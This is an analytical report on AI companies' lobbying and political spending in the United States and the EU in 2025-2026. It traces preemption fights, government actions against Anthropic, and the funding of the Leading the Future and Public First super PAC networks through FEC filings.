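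Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined for the same months, up 23% on the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the spring, but the companies' own figures add up to only $4.42 million. POGO, a watchdog group, may have added outside firms' fees to the companies' totals. The rise is probably real, but the $7.5 million isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

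These sums do not measure opposition to regulation. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic, which reported spending more than Nvidia or OpenAI in the spring, is one of them. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

Spending can also rise because a company is in trouble. Anthropic's record quarter included a Commerce Department order that took two of its models off the market. Nvidia tripled its lobbying spending to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, while it was fighting for permission to sell chips to China, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The White House later reversed its ban on advanced chip sales to China, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes as a reward for big spenders.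 Nvidia did get much of what it wanted, but it spent only $4.9 million in all of 2025, which is little for a company of its size. Other explanations for the reversal, such as Nvidia's value to the American economy, are at least as plausible.

Companies don't have to report some of their most valuable access to government. Issue One lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz among the members of a White House advisory council on AI. Lobbying disclosure law exempts what people say while taking part in a formal federal advisory committee, so a seat on one can give a company regular contact with the administration that doesn't count toward its lobbying total.

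### Requests that aren't about safety

A lab's published safety plan covers only some of what it wants from the government. In October 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office about energy and manufacturing (Lehane, 2025). He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. He also asked for faster environmental permits, grants and loans for manufacturers, and a federal tax credit widened to cover AI servers and data centres.

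A tax credit for data centres is close to a cash subsidy, which George Stigler put first on his list of things industries want from governments. The credit would not give OpenAI much of an advantage over Google, Meta and Microsoft, because they build data centres too. But it does give OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who decide on credits and permits, and those officials may also have views on state AI laws.

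By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were also both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), though their federal plans barely mention this concern. The warnings could be right, but a company that wants restrictions on its competitors' products should propose them in writing, so that people can check how far they go.

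### Three attempts to override state laws

Preemption is easier to follow than most federal lobbying because its supporters have tried several times, on different terms. Readers can check what federal rule each attempt would have put in place of the state laws.

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI made an early proposal to give companies relief from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with federal testers. For those companies, a voluntary arrangement would have replaced compulsory state rules.

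In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, with no federal standard in exchange. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ban in the New York Times as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

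The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but that margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, just after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, according to Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*.

Massoglia found that Altman gave Cruz and Blackburn $3,300 each in October 2024, the legal maximum at the time. In 2025 he gave the maximum to Tillis and to Brett Guthrie, the House committee chair who backed the moratorium. Blackburn proposed the amendment that killed the moratorium, so Altman's donation evidently didn't buy her vote, though donations may have made it easier for him to get a meeting.

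Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, using the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators often try to attach proposals to it that might fail alone. House leaders could not get enough support for preemption, and the bill passed without it.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also told his advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law. The order gave the public no new protection.

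In March 2026, the advisers recommended that Congress override state laws that burdened AI development but leave states free to protect children and prosecute fraud. They also opposed creating a new AI regulator. The same month, Blackburn published a draft bill that offered more in exchange, including a duty on developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Congress did not pass either proposal.

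OpenAI's June 2026 plan would override state laws only on frontier safety risks and would put federal duties in their place. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, says that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others want "blanket AI preemption", but that no longer describes OpenAI's published position. OpenAI could have asked for more in private, but its lobbying reports are too vague to show whether it has.

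### Congress after the midterms

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes another ban on state AI laws with nothing in exchange very unlikely. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

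Democrats can now block a preemption bill that lacks strict safeguards, and Trump can veto one that includes them. If they can't agree, the state laws stay in force, subject to any court challenges. A lab that prefers the California standard to a stricter federal one can therefore call for a national law and object to every version of it without losing anything. In 2027, a lab can show that it supports a national law by naming a particular bill it would accept and continuing to support it after the drafting gets difficult.

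The outgoing Congress has not yet finished this year's defence bill. As of December 3, members were considering using it to tighten controls on AI chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's spring lobbying report lists export controls in that bill. Stricter controls would hold back Chinese competitors but would not address the safety of the American labs' own models.

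### Decisions that fall on one company

A law with a revenue threshold applies to every company above it, while an official with wide discretion can act against a single company, whose competitors may then gain customers without having lobbied.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it didn't create a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI, which received a request rather than an order, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

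For 19 days, competitors could offer their best models to Anthropic's customers while Anthropic could not. There are no public figures on how many customers switched, and no public evidence that a competitor asked for the order. Such a request would be unlikely to show up in lobbying reports, because a company could disclose it as contact with the Commerce Department about "artificial intelligence". But the government also restricted GPT-5.6, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was directing the policy.

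According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Without that information, a lab can't tell whether the government approved a competitor's model faster or on easier terms. A government that treats companies unequally in secret also gives each one a reason to stay friendly with it, which could make their public statements about regulation less honest.

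The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has lasted longer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon denied that the dispute was about these limits. Platformer found the denial unconvincing, because the law limits military AI so little that only Anthropic's terms prevented such uses.

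In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. The designation can stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI clearly gained from this, but public evidence suggests it didn't seek the designation. OpenAI said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and that it had told the Pentagon so. Microsoft and a group of OpenAI and Google employees each filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon still weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by giving the Pentagon another source of similar technology.

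Courts have ruled differently on this designation and a parallel one made under another law. In August, a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

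That reasoning should also worry Anthropic's competitors. Any lab that updates its own models can influence them, so a future administration could make the same argument about OpenAI or Google. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has already subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large commercial loss to keep some limits on how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic supports regulation, because the company decides which limits to put in its contracts, whereas a law would let a court or an agency overrule it.

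### Hiring people from government

OpenAI hired Dean Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures. Ball had been a senior adviser in the White House science office and a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). He started on July 6 and reports to Jason Kwon, the executive who signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047.

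As a former official, Ball knows how the administration reaches its decisions and whom to call. That knowledge is useful to OpenAI, but hiring him doesn't show that OpenAI had improper influence over the Action Plan. He left the White House in August 2025, ten months before OpenAI announced it was hiring him. He had also publicly condemned the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so his hiring is poor evidence of a campaign against that company.

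Anthropic has recruited from both parties. Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on AI and technology policy in the Biden White House, joined the company in 2025. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. Sacks has pointed to the Biden officials as evidence of Anthropic's political sympathies, though their expertise would explain the hires just as simply.

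Lobbying forms give only limited information about such hires. When a company first lists someone as a lobbyist, it must disclose any senior federal post that person held in the past twenty years. Ball's job is to study AI risks, employment and the relationship between labs and governments, and OpenAI won't have to list him if he spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying.

### How the labs behaved in Brussels

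Europe is a useful comparison because the European Union has passed a broad AI law. The EU's transparency rules also let journalists obtain some of what companies send to officials. Billy Perrigo of TIME used those rules to get the documents behind *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

The draft AI Act put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring workers or scoring loan applicants. Some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too, because customers could use them for these tasks. In 2022, OpenAI told the European Commission that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, even though people might use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave them separate, lighter duties.

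Altman was touring the world at the time, calling for regulation of advanced AI. In May 2023, a week or so after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. His positions didn't strictly contradict each other, because someone can want licences for future, more dangerous models and still think that GPT-3 needs less paperwork than an AI system used in hospitals. But OpenAI was asking for stricter treatment under a licensing law that would have little effect on it for years, and for lighter treatment under a European law that was about to apply to products it was already selling.

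Other companies wanted similar changes, and OpenAI's argument had some merit, so it's hard to say how much difference its lobbying made. The final Act, adopted in 2024, did impose duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, including testing and incident reporting. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold Anthropic later proposed for the United States.

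The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Signing the code was a modest commitment, because the Act binds developers whether they sign or not, and the code gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign and must still satisfy the law some other way, which probably made compliance less convenient and lost it some goodwill in Brussels. Its refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that its objection to the code was sincere. The signatures of Anthropic and OpenAI show that they preferred the simpler way to comply, but not that they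 would have supported the Act.

The campaign to delay the law began before the code was finished. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet and Meta, asked the EU to pause the Act's implementation. Google could therefore sign the code in its own name while its trade association asked for a delay. More than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French lab Mistral, also sought a delay in July, asking for a two-year pause.

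In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027. The delay would mainly help companies that use AI in hiring, lending and similar fields, and the labs that sell models to them. The proposal would not change the separate duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

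## Tracing who pays for the political groups

A lobbying report carries the company's name, but the committees that buy election adverts with AI money have names such as "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy", and their adverts often don't mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that both main networks ran some adverts friendly to Trump and others hostile to him, depending on which voters they wanted to reach. To find out who paid, a voter has to trace the committee's funders, and sometimes the funders' funders.

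### What each kind of group has to reveal

| | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Employee-funded PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | People, companies, unions and other groups, without limit | The same, without limit | A company's staff, up to $5,000 a year each |
| What it can do | Buy election adverts and fund other super PACs | Lobby, run issue adverts, do some election work and fund super PACs | Give directly to candidates, within limits |
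| Donors it must name | Anyone who gives more than $200 in a year | Usually none | Anyone who gives more than $200 in a year |

Super PACs and employee-funded PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) quarterly or monthly in an election year. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, Schedule A of the filing lists money received, Schedule B lists money paid out, and Schedule E lists spending for or against candidates.

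Super PACs must report their adverts much sooner than their donors. A committee has 48 hours to report independent expenditures of $10,000 or more, and 24 hours to report $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election. These reports name the candidate and the company that was paid, but not the donors, who can stay hidden for months.

When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit as its donor, but the public usually can't find out who funded the nonprofit. The nonprofit's tax return shows its larger grants, but not who gave it the money. A return for 2026 isn't due until May 2027, half a year after the election.

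Another rule bars companies with federal contracts from contributing to federal candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs. The ban begins when a company starts negotiating a contract and lasts until it finishes the work. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, and Anthropic was supplying it when it made its first large political gift, so neither could safely give company money to a federal super PAC.

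The ban does not stop a contractor's executives from giving their own money, or its staff from funding a PAC. It also does not cover gifts to a nonprofit for work unrelated to elections, or gifts to influence a state election. A lab's absence from a super PAC's donor list is therefore weak evidence that it stayed out of the campaign.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company and government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate company, Perplex AI. The gift may qualify for another exception, because the FEC has sometimes allowed contributions from a contractor's affiliates if they were genuinely separate and had their own money. Nothing public shows whether Perplex AI meets that standard.

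### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with what Fortune (2025) described as $100 million for AI-friendly politicians. Its first filing, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that it received $50.1 million in contributions in 2025. All but $100,000 of that came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans.

The table also includes later gifts and gifts made directly to the network's other super PACs. The data on these gifts comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracking project by Molly White.

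| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplex AI | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| October 21, 2025 | Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 |
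| 2025 | Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir | American Mission | $250,000 |
| February 11, 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |

Lonsdale's amount is an inference. Transformer names him as a donor to American Mission, and Citation Needed shows the committee raising only $250,000 for itself.

Andreessen Horowitz's August gift of $25 million is easy to count twice. Because the firm is a partnership, the filing also attributes $12.5 million of the gift to each of its two founders. Adding those amounts to the firm's $25 million gives a false total of $50 million.

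Leading the Future passes most of its money to other groups, including Think Big, which spends money for and against Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which works in Republican races. Each received $5 million on December 15, 2025, and another $5 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports a further $10 million each in the second quarter. These payments total $20 million for each group.

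American Mission Florida received $3 million in early 2026. It is a state committee, so anyone following its spending has to look in Florida's records. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida.

The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and presents support for the industry as grassroots opinion. Leading the Future gave it $500,000 on October 9, 2025. According to Transformer, the nonprofit almost certainly has other donors, whom it doesn't have to name.

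The newest committee, Building the Future, backs candidates who favour data centres and started advertising only in mid-October 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the committee spent $2.51 million supporting one Republican senator but had reported no receipts as of September 30. The last regular report before the election covered money received up to October 14, so the committee didn't have to disclose later donors until December 3, a month after the vote.

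### The crypto group it copied

Leading the Future borrowed this structure from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry builds a very large fund, spends heavily against a few candidates who want stricter rules, and supports allies in both parties.

Fairshake had a Democratic arm and a Republican one, as Leading the Future does. It also ran adverts that didn't mention crypto, including in 2024, when it spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. A committee doesn't need voters to care about the law it wants if it can defeat a candidate on another issue.

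The two networks share people and money as well as a method. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two main strategists, also worked for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest funders. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* finds that AI-industry sources gave Fairshake another $23.8 million in the 2026 election cycle. Andreessen Horowitz invests in both crypto and AI, so some of that money was probably meant to influence crypto policy, and the full amount should not be added to the total for AI politics.

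### Public First

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced Public First Action in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action is the nonprofit at the top of their organisation. It funds a bipartisan super PAC called Public First and two party arms, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

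Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action on February 12, and the company gave another $20 million on July 21. Public First Action may use both gifts for public education and policy work, but not to influence an election.

Koltai found that Public First Action had nevertheless given its super PACs $24.3 million: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, all of that came from other donors, whom it hasn't named. Anthropic's money could still have helped the super PACs indirectly by paying for work that those donors would otherwise have funded.

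In June 2026 Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Known individual gifts to the super PACs come to less than $5 million. If the group had received the full $80 million and was not counting pledges, at least $55 million came from people or organisations the public can't identify. By Public First Action's figures, Anthropic had provided at most a quarter of the money by June, although Citation Needed describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic.

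Public First Action campaigns for transparency in AI while concealing its own donors, an irony that Transformer points out. The group declined to comment on the donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is generally standard in Washington, but Leading the Future, which Public First Action accuses of hiding its aims, names the donors to its super PACs.

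The names of people who gave directly to the Public First super PAC are public. These are the largest gifts from individuals up to September 30, as listed in Transformer's tracker, with dates from Citation Needed's *Public First*.

| Donor | Employer | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1 million | May 4, 2026 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 | June 8 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | June 11 |
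| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | – |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 | June 8 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | June 10 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | – |

Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000. Leike also gave $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy, and Todor Markov of Meta's AI lab gave it $50,000, so staff at four of the five frontier developers have funded the network.

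About four-fifths of the money that individuals gave to the Public First super PAC came from people at Anthropic. Citation Needed lists these gifts, which total $3,154,900, under "Anthropic PBC", although they all came from employees. Donors must state their employer, and trackers often group gifts by employer. The same practice makes the Brockmans' $25 million look like money from OpenAI. Anyone quoting such a figure should check whether the company itself gave the money.

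### Meta, AnthroPAC and the smaller groups

Meta has concentrated on state elections, where the federal contractor ban doesn't apply. Jenkins, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million. An unofficial tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million of that under American Tech Excellence and $20 million under META California. Two other Meta-backed committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, work in Texas and Illinois.

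The $65 million is the amount available, so it is wrong to report it as spent. In June the tracker had found only $1.9 million of spending by the Meta groups, and it described the two largest as dormant. The total may be higher, because state committees file with state agencies and no single database covers them all. Meta also joined Google in funding California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for legislative races.

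Anthropic registered an employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) says it will give to both parties. Many large companies have a PAC like this. Each employee can give at most $5,000, so 200 employees giving the maximum would raise $1 million, no more than Amodei gave Public First in one day. A contribution from AnthroPAC is easier to connect to Anthropic than an advert by Jobs and Democracy, because AnthroPAC chooses the candidate and reports the gift.

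Two Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026. The group says its supporters include union members and AI safety researchers. Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz are the two businesses most closely associated with the group's opponent. The group is small, with nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of June.

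On the other side, David Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. It doesn't have to name its donors either.

### From a donor to an advert against Alex Bores

On March 16, 2026, Think Big spent $256,692 opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer (2026). Tracing this money forward from its source takes four steps.

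1. Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million in August 2025, and the Brockmans gave $25 million in September.
2. Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million on December 15, and the same amount again in early 2026. The only other known gift to Think Big was Conway's $500,000.
3. Think Big spent the money on an advert and reported the candidate, the amount and the date.
4. Think Big sent nearly all of its payments to a Delaware company called Lantern Production Consultants.

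The gifts went into one account, so nobody can say whose money bought this advert. But in December the account held almost exactly equal amounts from the investors and the Brockmans, so it's reasonable to attribute about half of the first $5 million transfer to each.

The money can be traced only as far as Lantern. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* found that by the spring Think Big had paid Lantern over $6.4 million, or 96.8% of its disbursements. American Mission had paid over $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its disbursements, to another Delaware company, Summit Ridge Media Group.

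Those sums have since grown considerably. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which counted $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge by late October. The two companies received a total of $38.7 million for work that included producing adverts, placing them and giving advice.

On May 5, Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate. The law lets a committee report a single payment to an advertising agency without listing everyone the agency pays in turn. Campaign Legal Center argues that this doesn't apply when the payment goes to a company that exists only on paper to pass money on. Lantern and Summit Ridge were registered on the same day, a few weeks before the spending began. Both gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments,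 FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

Leading the Future has said its methods are legal. The watchdog's explanation fits the facts better than the idea that two new firms learned within weeks to make films, buy television time and run campaigns, but proving it would require the companies' invoices. The FEC could demand the invoices, but in October it didn't have enough commissioners to act on complaints.

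Campaign Legal Center suggests that the real suppliers may not want their other clients to know who they work for. Political consultants usually serve one party, so working for a network that funds both is awkward for them.

Leading the Future paid about $386,000, or roughly 72% of its operating costs, to a firm called Prusik Partners in 2025 for services including legal fees, travel and strategy. Tech Oversight Project (2026) alleges that the arrangement hides who the group's consultants are.

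### From an advert back to a donor in Ohio

Public First's money is easier to trace backwards, starting with the spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) covers adverts supporting Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio. In April the committee paid Bryson Gillette, an established communications firm, $500,000.63, made up of $18,000 to produce the adverts, $57,720 to place them online and $424,280.63 for television time.

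The public can therefore see from the report which firm did the work and roughly what each part cost, but can't see this from Think Big's payments to Lantern.

Jobs and Democracy had about $1 million in the bank at the end of March, three weeks before it bought these adverts. Most of its money had come from Public First Action, with another $740,000 from the Public First super PAC. A researcher can look up the super PAC's donors but not Public First Action's, because the nonprofit doesn't name them.

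Even disclosed gifts came to light too late for some voters. Four Anthropic employees gave Public First about $2.15 million between June 8 and June 11. On June 12, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was supporting Bores in the June 23 primary. Jobs and Democracy's last full report before the vote covered only the period through June 3. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), the public learned of Amodei's May gift only from filings released on July 15, three weeks after Bores lost.

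This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, but the FEC did question Jobs and Democracy PAC in July about late 48-hour reports. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), its treasurer promised better procedures. He also explained that a supplier had fully refunded one online advertising payment, but the original sum still appeared in the list of election spending because of how the filing software handles corrections.

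### Why the published totals differ

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| What the group said it had raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| What reached its federal super PACs, without counting transfers between them | About $75.9 million | Over $28 million |
| What its groups passed to one another | At least $43.5 million | About $28.6 million |
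| What it spent for or against federal candidates, as Citation Needed counts it | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

The first row is the least reliable, because a group can announce money that donors have only promised. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but its lead super PAC had reported receiving $50.3 million. Some of the gap may be money for Build American AI, which doesn't report it. Some must be unpaid pledges, including one Brockman later withdrew. When Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million in February, Tech Oversight Project could not tell whether it was new money or payment of an earlier pledge.

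Some sources then repeat these announced totals as if they were official. Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings, and Campaign Legal Center also says the network raised that amount, but the filings show a little over $75 million from the donors in question.

The third row explains another common mistake, which is counting transfers within the network as new money. When Leading the Future sends Think Big $5 million, Leading the Future reports a payment and Think Big reports a receipt, but the network's total funds don't change. Citation Needed gives the network's combined fundraising as $80.8 million, but the donations it lists add up to only about $75.9 million. The difference is almost certainly the first transfer to Think Big. NOTUS reports that Think Big's $5.5 million in 2025 consisted of $5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from Conway.

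Leaving out transfers between political groups understates how much the receiving group took in. Citation Needed shows Jobs and Democracy raising $2.9 million and spending $16 million, which would be impossible if both figures were complete. Transformer reports that the group had received $20.74 million by September 30, mostly from Public First Action.

A group's reported spending can include transfers to related groups. Koltai's figure of about $52 million for Leading the Future's disbursements includes the $40 million it sent to its party arms, so adding the arms' spending on adverts would count much of the same money twice. Trackers that use the same FEC data also disagree. Transformer counts $18.49 million of election spending by Jobs and Democracy, about $2.5 million more than Citation Needed. Part of the gap comes from later spending, and entries like the refunded advert could account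 for some of the rest.

The total of Schedule A contributions shows how much donors put into a network, provided it leaves out gifts from the network's own groups. Gifts from a nonprofit in the network should still count if its donors are secret. Schedule E is better for measuring election spending because it excludes salaries, transfers and money still in the bank. Neither schedule includes most of Meta's spending in the states.

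## Deciding whether a political group speaks for a lab

Donor records show that OpenAI's president paid for a large part of Leading the Future and that Anthropic paid for a good part of Public First. They don't show whether either company directs the group's work or approves of it. If a lab's lobbyists offer to cooperate with a state legislator in the same week that a committee funded by the lab's president runs adverts against her, she has to decide which of them represents the company.

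Five tests help with that decision.

1. Who funds the group? A gift from the company is a closer link than a gift from an executive. The donor's share of the budget also matters, because a group can ignore someone who provides 2% of its money more easily than someone who provides a third.
2. Who founded it, and who advises it? A person who chooses a group's leaders can shape it for years without giving it any money.
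3. Do its positions match the lab's? Agreement on something the whole industry wants is weak evidence. It's more useful to look at what the group did when the lab changed its mind or the main donors disagreed.
4. Does the lab benefit from the link? A company can gain from a group it doesn't control if legislators treat the company more carefully for fear of the group's adverts.
5. Does the lab publicly disagree with the group? Criticising a particular advert costs a lab more than issuing a general disclaimer, especially before an election.

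### OpenAI and Leading the Future

The Brockmans' $25 million is roughly a third of the money the super PAC Leading the Future has raised, according to the Tech Oversight Project. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that Greg Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a "personal capacity".

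Other executives' donations support that distinction. Gizmodo found that only a handful of them made political contributions in 2025, mostly of a few thousand dollars, and that Sam Altman's largest was $7,000. But people can spend their own money for their employer's benefit. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, Brockman told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Lovely also quotes Theodore Schleifer of the New York Times, who thinks the whole point of such a gift is that "you can have it both ways". The company can disown the donation or take credit for it, depending on who is asking.

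Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, ties the lab to the group more closely than the money does. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in the early conversations that led to the group. OpenAI confirms that the group's founders consulted Lehane while setting it up, but says he "has no current involvement". Lehane told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since its launch. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile of him, cites a report in The Information that he "provides informal advice", which is hard to reconcile with what he told WIRED.

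Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that people in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that doesn't confirm the rumour. Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded Encode, an opponent of OpenAI. The June 1 statement discusses Brockman's donation but omits Lehane's part in founding Leading the Future, which is the group's most direct connection to OpenAI's political staff.

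Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has also described OpenAI as a funder. On May 3, he texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt. Leading the Future replied that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

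Both accounts could be accurate if Leamer thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. The Brockmans had provided about half of the money Leading the Future had raised when it gave Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025, so they could have helped fund the nonprofit without donating to it directly. If that explains Leamer's texts, the texts aren't evidence of a secret corporate gift, but they do show that the "personal capacity" distinction meant little to a senior person in the network.

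The group's positions in 2025 don't help much in deciding whose views it held, because OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Fortune noted when the group launched. Its $10 million campaign for preemption later that year could have reflected either donor's views.

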